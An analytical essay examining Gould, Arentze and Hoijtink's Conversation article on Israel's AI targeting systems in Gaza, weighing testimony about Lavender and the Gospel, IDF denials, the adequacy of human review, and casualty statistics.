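# Lauren Gould, Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink on Israel's AI targeting systems in Gaza

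## What had been reported about Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

In April 2024 Lauren Gould, Linde Arentze and Marijn Hoijtink, researchers who study contemporary warfare, published *Gaza war* in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The article is about three computer systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used to find targets in the Gaza Strip after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The researchers argue that such systems speed up targeting, weaken human oversight and increase harm to civilians.

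Lavender reportedly rates how likely each resident of Gaza is to be a militant. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerts officers when a marked person enters his home. Software of this kind, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides, is called a decision-support system. Requiring a person to approve the machine's recommendation before anyone uses force is known as keeping a "human in the loop". Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink mainly criticise the comfort that people take in that phrase.

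Gould is an associate professor of conflict studies at Utrecht University. She and Jessica Dorsey, who works on international humanitarian law, lead the university's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, a research programme whose partners include Amnesty International and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths from air strikes. The programme began in December 2022, ten months before the war. The university says its questions include how autonomous algorithmic warfare technologies really are and what effect they have where armies deploy them. *Gaza War* lists Arentze at the NIOD Institute for War, Holocaust and Genocide Studies in Amsterdam. She is also a doctoral candidate under Gould on Utrecht's *Assembling the Western Way of War*, a study of how Dutch and NATO warfare changed over two decades in Afghanistan. Hoijtink works on international relations at the University of Antwerp.

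Their article bases its description of the software on two investigations by Yuval Abraham, a journalist in Jerusalem, for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The article contains no interviews with people who used the systems.

The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared on 30 November 2023 and introduced most foreign readers to the Gospel. Abraham spoke to seven people who worked or had once worked in Israeli intelligence, some of them in the air force, and added Palestinian testimony and official statements. The second, *‘Lavender’*, came out on 3 April 2024. Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and worked first-hand with AI that generates targets. The intelligence sources in both articles are anonymous.

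The Conversation article adds the two groups together and speaks of 13 officials "working with" the three systems. This slightly overstates their involvement, because several of the first seven described earlier wars and only some of them spoke about the Gospel at all. The article also doesn't make clear how much comes from one officer, whom Abraham calls B. He is the source for both the figure of 37,000 potential targets and the claim about spending 20 seconds on each. But the six were not all critics with a grievance, and those who approved of a practice had less reason to invent its uglier details. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and another officer defended accepting mistakes over junior militants because "there is no time to incriminate every target."

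After Abraham's reporting, The Washington Post also investigated the systems, in an article that the NZ Herald republished. It interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with them and obtained its own documents. Some of those people said that automation had made it easier to generate large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants.

### From a rating to a strike

Abraham's officers described a change of policy. In earlier wars, they said, a "human target" was a senior militant whom the army could kill in his own home even with civilians nearby. Before such a strike, an officer had to "incriminate" the man by cross-checking the evidence that he held a senior position, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was at home. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. The number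 of targets grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, and according to B., nobody knew who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them.

According to Abraham, the army gave the Lavender software data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate armed group. The software learned which recorded characteristics, or "features", they had in common. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. The more incriminating features a person had, the higher the rating.

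One source, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He worried that if the software was trained to treat a rescue worker's phone habits as those of a militant, it would also flag other civilians who communicate in the same way.

Someone has to set the rating above which the army treats a person as a potential target. According to B., the army lowered this threshold on days when it ran short of targets. The list then grew and began to include police officers and civil defence staff. The figure of 37,000, which four of the six sources gave, is therefore better read as the list's peak size than as a fixed list of names. It is about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. The earlier +972 report had put Israel's own estimate of Hamas's membership at roughly 30,000.

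At first officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of its results by hand and found 90 percent of them correct, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Officers now checked only that the person was male, which took about 20 seconds.

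To decide where and when to strike, the army used surveillance systems that could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house. Tracking programs, including "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once and alerted the targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing, subject to a limit on how many civilians the army expected the strike to kill.

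In the first two weeks, the tracking lists contained several thousand people: Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said the lists later included everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

The reports describe separate programs, with people carrying lists between them, in one source's account by copying and pasting. People chose the training data, moved the threshold, loaded names into the tracker and approved the strikes. The Conversation article simplifies this somewhat. It describes all three systems as recognising the features of militants and making predictions: Lavender that a person belongs to Hamas, the Gospel that a building houses such a person, and "Where's Daddy?" that such a person has entered his home. Abraham, however,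 describes "Where's Daddy?" as locating people whom the army has already marked, and nothing he reports about it requires the program to judge who is a militant.

### The Gospel and its buildings

Public knowledge of the Gospel depends much less on anonymous testimony, because the IDF announced the system. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a short post on the military's website on 2 November 2023 described how its targets directorate was using the Gospel to produce targets rapidly from the latest intelligence. +972 Magazine quotes the statement that the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace." A senior intelligence official added that the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants.

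The anonymous sources said that the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad live. They said that a person checks each target before the attack but need not take long. One source from the targets directorate said that staff worked from a checklist and felt judged by the number of targets they produced. Five sources confirmed that each target file also states how many civilians a strike on a home would probably kill.

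Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the IDF, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "here the machine produced 100 targets in one day." He was speaking of the May 2021 war and of the directorate, which the army had set up in 2019 around AI. The Conversation article credits the comparison to "intelligence officers" talking about the Gospel, but Kochavi had commanded the whole army, and he did not name the Gospel in the passage that +972 quotes. His daily figure is of the same order of magnitude as the one Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* gave for the later war, when it put the directorate's output in autumn 2023 at some 150 targets a day.

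*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, considered it unlikely that even the IDF had an AI sophisticated and autonomous enough to produce targets complete with estimates of civilian casualties. This doubt conflicts less with the testimony than it seems to, because the sources describe staff preparing and reviewing the files. It does count against the idea that the Gospel turns raw data into a finished order to strike.

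The two +972 reports also seem slightly inconsistent. In the November report, the Gospel proposed the homes of junior militants as targets. In April, Abraham wrote that the Gospel marks structures that the army says militants operate from, while Lavender marks people, whom the tracking software then follows home. Both systems may have been used to target homes, or the earlier sources may have used one name for several programs.

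### A database or a prediction?

The IDF has never accepted Abraham's account of Lavender. It told him that its software consisted of "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and that an analyst must examine every target independently. It told the Guardian, which published its own report on Lavender, that this was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and that it was not a list of people whom the army could attack. The IDF also denied using any AI that identifies terrorists "or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist."

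The Conversation article quotes only the first half of that denial. It leaves out the clause about prediction and the IDF's description of Lavender as a database.

Two months later the IDF (2024) published a longer explanation, which confirms both names. According to the IDF, the Gospel, first used in operations in 2021, merges separate sets of data and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine more closely. Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that connects information about members of armed groups. The IDF says that neither may be the sole basis for identifying a target, that an authorised officer must approve what the analyst proposes, and that a commander decides whether to strike. The page does not mention "Where's Daddy?", so the evidence for its existence and workings comes from Abraham's sources.

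The IDF last updated this document in October 2026, and its wording on the Gospel has become more modest. In November 2023 the IDF said the system helped "produce targets at a fast pace"; now it says the system offers suggestions and cannot generate targets on its own. The IDF also denies that its tools select targets autonomously, though Abraham did not quite claim that they did. The officers he interviewed said that people approved the targets, but too quickly and with too little information. The document does not address whether Lavender gives people a rating, nor does it repeat the April denial that the IDF tries to predict who is a terrorist.

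That denial was hard to reconcile with what an IDF officer had said in public. In 2023 a man introduced as Colonel Yoav, who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI week. Ynetnews and other Israeli outlets covered the talk at the time. He said his unit had used AI in the May 2021 war to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. The Jerusalem Post reported that he described the method as being to start from known groups, work out each member's close circle, calculate relevant features, "rank results and determine thresholds", and then improve the algorithm with feedback from intelligence officers. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a tool, in operation at that time, that locates "dangerous people" from a list of people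 already incriminated. He also stressed that people make the decisions.

Those are the steps that Abraham's sources attribute to Lavender, in the same order. The Guardian published video of the lecture after the IDF's denial, and the Conversation article used it as a rebuttal. It does rebut the general denial, because it shows that Unit 8200 had software that estimated who was a militant from resemblance to known ones. It is weaker evidence that this software was Lavender. Colonel Yoav did not use the name. The software he described was in use in 2021 and, by his count, the new digital methods helped produce 200 targets in that year's war, while Abraham's sources said that the army developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war. Lavender could be a successor to that software, or the same tool used on a far larger scale.

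The article also draws on a book, *The Human-Machine Team*, published in English in 2021 under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." It proposes a "target machine" to relieve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, though it too leaves the final decision to attack with a person. The author was Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024) recalls that the Guardian identified him earlier that year, after the book's sale on Amazon revealed his identity. The book is good evidence of what a very senior officer wanted, but much weaker evidence of what his unit went on to build.

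The Conversation article takes its best-known details from the book without saying so. It lists three features that the systems are "reportedly" trained to recognise: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. Abraham gives all three as examples from Sariel's guide to building a target machine, and Sariel does not mention Lavender by name. Officers who used Lavender say it mistakenly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people carrying a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Patterns of communication evidently counted for a good deal. The claim that Lavender also counted changes of address is an inference from the book.

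## Why do the authors say a human in the loop is not enough?

In The Conversation, Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink accept that a person approved the targets but argue that the approval had come to mean very little, with officers "merely rubber stamping" the software's recommendations. The software produces more targets than people could, so officers spend less time on each. A reassuring accuracy figure encourages them to trust the machine, and because people tend to think of computer output as objective, a recommendation looks sounder than it is.

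The researchers say such systems alter "human-machine-human interactions". Most discussion of the human in the loop concerns an officer and a machine, but they add the person at the other end, whom the officer knows only as a rating or an address. They therefore start from the officers who carry out the attacks and the civilians who live through them, rather than from people in power. This makes sense for a question about oversight, since only the officers know how long they looked, even if a general can describe the procedure.

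The argument also depends on what officers told one journalist, Yuval Abraham. Even the total of 13 officials is correct only if nobody spoke to him for both of his reports, which readers can't check because the sources are anonymous.

### More targets, less time

The figures for the rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day come from Kochavi, not from the officers the authors credit. Common Dreams, an American news site, had misattributed them to an anonymous source months earlier. The comparison is also uneven, because Kochavi said "there were times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year", which sets quiet years against the eleven-day war of May 2021.

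The number of targets the army attacked in each war is a fairer measure. +972 Magazine collected the totals, and the daily averages follow from them.

| War | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

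The army could evidently hit more than 100 targets a day before it set up its AI-based targets directorate in 2019, but it could not keep finding new ones. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept striking targets at more than twice its fastest earlier rate.

Software is only part of the explanation, because in 2021 the air force ran short of targets even with the machine Kochavi praised. By 2023 the army had also widened its definition of a human target, and in Abraham's account it turned to automation because people could not process so many names. B. said superiors "really shouted at us" for more. So the pressure for speed came from commanders at least as much as from the technology. Still, they could hardly have carried out the policy by hand. *Israel accused of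 using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, published in The Conversation, cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The evidence that officers spent less time on each target comes mostly from B. He spent his 20 seconds checking that a marked person was male, which he could do by listening to a voice, and he told Abraham that he did dozens of these checks a day. Permission to bomb then followed, "subject to an examination of collateral damage." The authors' shortened quotation omits that condition, so the 20 seconds can look like the time spent on the whole decision to strike, when it is one officer's estimate for one stage. The rule behind these checks has better support, because Abraham cites several sources for the claim that, for junior militants, the army required no identity check beyond the person's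 sex.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Even at 100 names a day, B. would have spent only 33 minutes a day on this check. The army may have had enough people to look for longer. If a proper examination took an hour, 200 analysts working ten hours a day would get through 37,000 names in under three weeks, and Kochavi said that the targets directorate included hundreds of officers and soldiers. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has published how long a proper examination takes, and those people had other work. But it suggests that the army chose where to use its labour, and one of Abraham's officers defended that choice, saying of a junior militant that "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it."

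### What the 90 percent figure can and cannot show

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink write that any accuracy figure that sounds reasonably high makes people more likely to rely on the software because "it allows trust to be delegated to the AI system." The testimony fits this closely. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists because a sample was found to be 90 percent correct. One officer told Abraham that under the resulting rule, even without knowing that the machine was right about a person, "you know that statistically it's fine."

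If Lavender marked 37,000 people and got 10 percent of them wrong, it wrongly marked 3,700. That number is only an illustration. The 10 percent figure comes from a sample of several hundred names. If the sample was 300 names drawn at random, sampling error alone would put the true number anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. The list also grew and shrank as the army moved the rating threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. A lower threshold lets in people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of mistakes probably rose as the list got longer.

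Being marked also did not always lead to a strike. A strike depended on the tracking and the limit on expected civilian deaths, and one source said the army would not attack a junior militant in a high-rise because it did not want to use an expensive precision bomb on him.

The true error rate could also be higher than 10 percent. Abraham writes that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", which is looser than membership of its military wing. If the checkers counted a police officer as affiliated, he would have been recorded as a correct result. The sample may also have missed what B. called the most common error, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or "just a random man" and the army bombed that man's house instead. Even a list that was accurate when checked would become less accurate as people fled and swapped phones.

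Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink say that a 10 percent error rate over 37,000 decisions "will inherently result in" devastation, but that depends on whether anyone catches the errors later. According to Abraham's sources, the army checked a target's sex because it assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, and nothing in the procedure would have caught a civilian man. No one has published an error rate for human analysts identifying junior militants in Gaza, so we can't tell from Lavender's 90 percent accuracy whether it was worse than the people it replaced.

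### Did officers think the machine was objective?

The authors offer less evidence for their claim that computer output looks objective. They attribute this appearance to "the value that we generally ascribe to computer-based systems." Over-reliance on automated advice is usually called automation bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists it as a likely cause of the hurried reviews, along with pressure for quantity and "old-fashioned analyst fatigue."

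Before the public knew about Lavender, the lawyers Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin had raised a related worry in the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024). They asked what human supervision adds when the machine's output is statistical correlations that the commander only partly understands. They argued that commanders already struggled to question ordinary intelligence, and that an opaque algorithm is even harder to challenge. They also drew on work by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz about "routinization", in which repetition keeps people from noticing that they are making a life-and-death decision.

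The officers Abraham interviewed knew that Lavender made mistakes, and roughly how often. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them said. This is rather different from automation bias, because an army that accepts a known error rate has made a policy decision. Teaching officers to be more sceptical of computers would not reverse that decision.

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink leave out B.'s reason for trusting the machine more than a grieving soldier, which was that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious point in favour of the software, because a grieving analyst, even with plenty of time, is not obviously a safer judge of who is a militant. But B. went on to say, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The authors could have used that remark as evidence for their own argument.

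### The dispute over independent review

The IDF maintains that its analysts had to examine each target independently. According to UPI (2024), IDF spokesman Shoshani described the commander's decision to strike as an additional, separate process. In its longer explanation, the IDF adds that the officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them.

Abraham's sources contradict this. They said that once the army had approved Lavender's lists, it essentially asked them to treat the machine's decision as an order.

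Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, suggested in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the IDF and the sources may both be telling the truth about different things. He noted that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second review. In his reading, the IDF describes what the tools are for and how the process is supposed to work, while the sources describe what happened in the first weeks of the war, when an aid to analysis became a "validation tool". This is plausible because the IDF's statements are mostly about what its directives require.

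Elliott's supporting figures are less persuasive. He calculated from IDF announcements that the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guessed that ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. But according to the sources, officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war. The early strike rate is therefore evidence of haste, but not of how officers treated Lavender after they received that permission. And if ten lawyers had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 17 minutes per target.

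The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, defend the tools. They say that software is only "a very preliminary" part of the process. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says that they sometimes send targets back. The charge of rubber-stamping would be much weaker if junior militants' cases were reviewed there, but Abraham's sources describe a shorter process for them.

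Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to Elliott's analysis in a comment beneath it. He argued that an army need not have a lawyer review every file, that anonymous testimony should be treated with extreme caution, and that technology can improve targeting and so reduce harm to civilians. Cox had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and he recalled that several times raising a concern had prevented a mistake that would have caused civilian casualties. He was defending militaries, but his experience is also good evidence that human review can work when the reviewer has expertise and colleagues listen to him. He pointed out that this experience came late in the Afghan war, in conditions nothing like the fighting in Gaza.

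### Bad review or impossible review?

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink write that such systems "inherently" make people less able to check whether a target is valid. That is a stronger claim than the testimony supports. B. told Abraham, "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused." Officers stopped checking properly because the army let them, and the software did not require the army to do so. The army also decided how loosely to define a Hamas operative and how far to lower the threshold. These are faults in how people designed and ran the review.

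Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines how armies can meet their legal duty to verify targets when they use such software, with Lavender as an example. Wolf separates legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In Gaza, this means deciding what sort of person the law allows the army to attack, whether a particular man fits that description, and whether he is the person now in the house. Listening for a male voice does little to answer any of these questions. An analyst who could see the evidence behind a rating, reject it without penalty and confirm who was carrying the phone would be a very different safeguard.

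The authors have a good reply, though they only hint at it. Armies want this software to get past the "human bottleneck" that the commander of Unit 8200 described in his book. Review thorough enough to catch the errors brings the bottleneck back, and in a war commanders will be under pressure to remove it. The number of targets adds to that pressure. C., an officer and one of Abraham's sources, said that when an attack fell through you moved on, because "you have another 36,000 waiting." This argument about what armies tend to do is stronger than the claim that the machines make oversight impossible. If Abraham's sources are right, Gaza shows that an army can satisfy a rule requiring human approval with almost no human judgement, though a single war can't show that every army would give in to the pressure.

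International negotiators have concentrated on weapons that need no human approval. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to begin drafting rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that countries have two years to propose regulations, which could be binding or optional. Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed them, according to a report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear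 and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding treaty.

Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* explains that the term generally means systems that can identify, select and attack targets "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack". A system whose targets an officer approves name by name falls outside that definition, however brief the review. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft by the expert group GGE on LAWS, calls for measures against automation bias and says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but it too concerns autonomous weapons.

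The wider debate about military AI comes closer to the authors' concern. At UN exchanges in June 2026, Bode (2026) described an emerging requirement that people have "sufficient capacity to exercise human agency" as a possible condition for complying with the laws of war. Applying that requirement would mean checking whether B. was in a position to say no.

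## Does AI targeting increase harm to civilians, as the authors say?

In The Conversation, Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink argue that AI targeting increases the deaths, injuries and loss of homes that bombing a city always causes. They also say that it harms people "in new and under-researched ways", by making ordinary wartime behaviour look suspicious and by keeping people guessing about what the system flags. There is a lot of evidence on the first claim, though much of it points to the army's rules rather than its software as the cause. There is far less evidence for the claim about new harms.

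### The rules for a strike

The officers Abraham interviewed described four decisions that would have killed many civilians whatever software the army used. The army targeted junior militants, attacked them in their family homes, dropped unguided bombs on them, and set in advance how many bystanders it would accept killing to kill one militant.

A., who served in a target operations room, told Abraham that the IDF bombed militants at home "without hesitation, as a first option" because it was easier. Several sources said no military activity took place in these homes. According to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people who died in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on the junior militants Lavender had marked, to save more expensive weapons. C. said this meant "literally destroying the whole house on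 top of its occupants."

One source put the collateral damage limit in the first weeks at 20 civilians per junior militant, and another put it at 15. The army accepted more than 100 on several occasions for a battalion or brigade commander. Abraham writes that it had previously allowed none for low-ranking militants. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a New York Times investigation that found a smaller change, from 10 civilians per strike to 20. The starting points may differ because Abraham's zero applies only to low-ranking militants.

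B. said that the limit dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. At five, he said, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because a house was off limits when the whole family was home. This is probably the best evidence for blaming policy, since a lower limit could spare a family without any change to the software.

A hypothetical example shows why the limit matters. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, each aimed at one man. It mistakes 10 civilians for militants, and every strike kills the target and five bystanders. Civilians make up 510 of the 600 dead, or 85 percent. If the software made no mistakes, the 500 bystanders would still die, and the civilian share would fall only to 83 percent. Killing one bystander per strike instead of five would save 400 people. The example suggests that critics who concentrate on Lavender's error rate are looking at the smaller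 problem.

The army also bombed homes before the software existed. According to +972 Magazine, the 2014 war killed 606 people from families whose homes the army bombed, about a quarter of that war's civilian dead. Some of the bombing in 2023 also needed no list of militants. Of the 2,687 targets the army hit in the first five days, 1,329 were what it calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said that the army attacks these mainly to shock Palestinian society into pressuring Hamas. On 9 October the IDF's spokesman said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy."

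RUSI concludes that failures to spare civilians "must be blamed solely on human choices." The experts in *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) likewise attributed the carnage to concerted human decisions. +972 published that article three weeks after the Lavender report.

### What the software added

Abraham's reporting supplies most of the evidence for blaming policy, but he thinks the software also contributed to the harm. He told Serhan (2024), in TIME's *How Israel Uses AI in Gaza*, that the systematic bombing of private houses was "the number one factor for the civilian casualties in Gaza" and that people had made that decision, but that AI allowed the army to take the practice "and then multiply it by a very large scale." Arab Reform Initiative quotes him as saying that Israel got "the effective results of carpet bombing" while keeping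 the legitimacy of a campaign based on data and targets.

Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser who defends the tools, gave TIME figures that support Abraham. He said that between 2010 and 2015, about 20 intelligence officers needed some 250 days to gather 200 to 250 targets, and that AI would now do the same work in a week. Each target therefore took at least 20 days of one officer's work. At that rate, 1,000 officers would have needed about two years to find 37,000 targets. Without AI, the army could still have decided to bomb every junior militant at home, but it could not have found them all in a few weeks.

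The casualty figures allow a rough test. The deaths below for the four earlier wars come from the records of B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, as tabulated in *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* (Ayoub, Chemaitelly and Abu-Raddad, 2024). The 2023 figure comes from the UN, and the number of targets in each war comes from +972 Magazine.

| War | Palestinians killed | Deaths per target attacked |
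|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 1,391 | 0.41 |
| 2012 | 167 | 0.11 |
| 2014 | 2,185 | 0.35 to 0.41 |
| 2021 | 233 | 0.16 |
| 2023, to about 10 November | 11,078 | 0.74 |

About seven times as many people died each day in the autumn of 2023 as in 2014. The army attacked roughly four times as many targets a day, and about twice as many people died per target. Software mainly helps the army attack faster, while rules about homes, bombs and bystanders should affect the number of deaths per target. This suggests that the faster pace contributed more to the rise in deaths, which supports Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink's argument. The comparison is rough, because the deaths include people killed by ground troops and "target" covers anything from a rocket launcher to a tower block. The pace also rose because the army had changed its policy on whom to attack, so software does not explain all of the fourfold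 increase.

Shereshevsky (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a legal argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The laws of war allow an army to attack any enemy fighter but don't oblige it to, and armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everyone. He argues that software removes this restraint, so destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking a rule. This is a better argument than the authors' own, because it would hold even if Lavender never made a mistake. He and Yuval Shany suggest some remedies, including allowing software-assisted strikes that harm civilians only against high-value targets. That would have ruled out most of the strikes on junior militants that Abraham's officers describe.

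Shereshevsky calls this a theoretical argument. He considers it an open question whether an army fighting a hated enemy in a city would destroy much less without the software, or would bomb as widely as its people could manage. The power targets suggest that Israel would still have done a great deal of damage without the software.

Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink also say that the machine's air of objectivity normalises killing and so leads to "more violence, not less." But in an experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians would die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. One experiment can't settle how officers behave in a war, and B. said that the machine's coldness made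 the work easier. Still, the experiment is some evidence against the general effect that Gould and her co-authors claim.

### Does AI make strikes more precise?

The IDF argues that better intelligence means fewer civilian deaths. Serhan notes that a West Point scholar thought more information could improve accuracy, and that this may have happened in May 2021, apparently the first war in which the IDF used AI. After that war, a senior official of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, spoke of "a huge sophistication" in the Israeli strikes, but he later apologised for the remark.

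Deaths per target were low in 2021 but slightly lower in 2012. Israel fought short air campaigns in both years, so the comparison does not suggest that AI made the difference. In 2021 the army still often warned people by dropping a small charge on the roof before destroying a building. In 2023 the air force's chief of staff said it no longer did this "where there is an enemy." If AI made the 2021 strikes more precise, that benefit was lost when the rules changed.

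RUSI distinguishes between a precise bomb, which lands where the crew aimed it, and a discriminate strike, which hits only the intended target. A guided 2,000-pound bomb is precise, but its lethal radius is hundreds of metres, so it may also kill people nearby. Similarly, targeting software can identify the right man but direct the bomb to his home, endangering his children.

RUSI thinks that planning software could save lives by showing officers how many civilians would die with each choice of bomb and timing. It saw no reason to doubt Israel's casualty estimates, but Abraham's sources said that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. They also said that the army several times bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time. Even a strict limit on civilian deaths protects people poorly if the software undercounts them. The technology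 contributed to the harm through these failures, so policy alone does not explain it.

### What share of the dead were civilians?

Ayoub and colleagues tried to estimate what share of the dead in each war were combatants. They assumed that only men aged 15 to 64 fight, and that civilians of every age and both sexes die at the same rate. They therefore counted any extra deaths among those men as combatant deaths. By this method, combatants made up 62 percent of the dead in 2008–09, 51 percent in 2014 and 13 percent in 2023.

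The last figure covers 6,745 people who died between 7 and 26 October 2023. Most of them probably died before the army approved Lavender's lists. B. said that the army attacked junior militants marked by AI in the first week, and the Gospel was also available. But the drop seems to have begun before the wholesale reliance on Lavender that Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink criticise. This fits the researchers' explanation that Israel's rules of engagement had changed.

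The model may count too many fighters or too few. Civilian men may die more often than women because they go out for food, and the model would count them as fighters, along with any civilians whom Lavender had wrongly marked. But militants who died in tunnels may never have reached the list. The paper also goes too far when it concludes from its "index of killing civilians" that civilians were the "primary focus" of the 2023 war. The index amounts to civilian deaths divided by combatant deaths, so a high value can't show what the army was aiming at.

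Airwars, a partner in Gould's research programme, counted at least 5,139 civilians killed in 25 days of October 2023. It recorded 65 incidents that each killed at least 20 civilians, nearly triple the number it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere.

The best-known later figure comes from *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Guardian from August 2025. It used a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, including 1,570 listed as "probably dead." The health ministry's death toll was then 53,000, and the investigation counted the remaining 83 percent as civilians.

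"At least" is too strong. The journalists' own sources said that the true number of dead militants was probably higher, because the database omits fighters whom the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The total death toll is probably too low as well, which would raise the civilian share. In January 2025 the outgoing chief of staff claimed that 20,000 militants had been killed. Even if that number is right, about 62 percent of the same 53,000 deaths would be civilian. The IDF did not dispute the findings when +972 first asked, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

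Researchers also dispute the total number of deaths. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites several studies that found no systematic over-reporting by Gaza's health ministry. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, put violent deaths in the first 15 months above 75,000, well over the ministry's count. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), they surveyed 2,000 households and found that women, children and the elderly made up 56.2 percent of these deaths. This figure leaves out all civilian men of fighting age, so it is not the civilian share. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin have challenged the sample. Eyal (2026) reports in *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* that they found one of nine interview teams recorded about a quarter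 of the violent deaths while visiting only a small fraction of the households. They also suspect that separated relatives reported the same death twice.

The civilian share of deaths may have changed considerably since. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from the conflict monitor ACLED for the offensive that began in March 2025. But The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported in 2026 that at least half of those killed since the October 2025 ceasefire were likely combatants. Different methods may explain part of the gap. None of these counts records which deaths followed a recommendation by Lavender or the Gospel, so they can show how deadly the war was for civilians but not how much AI contributed to those deaths.

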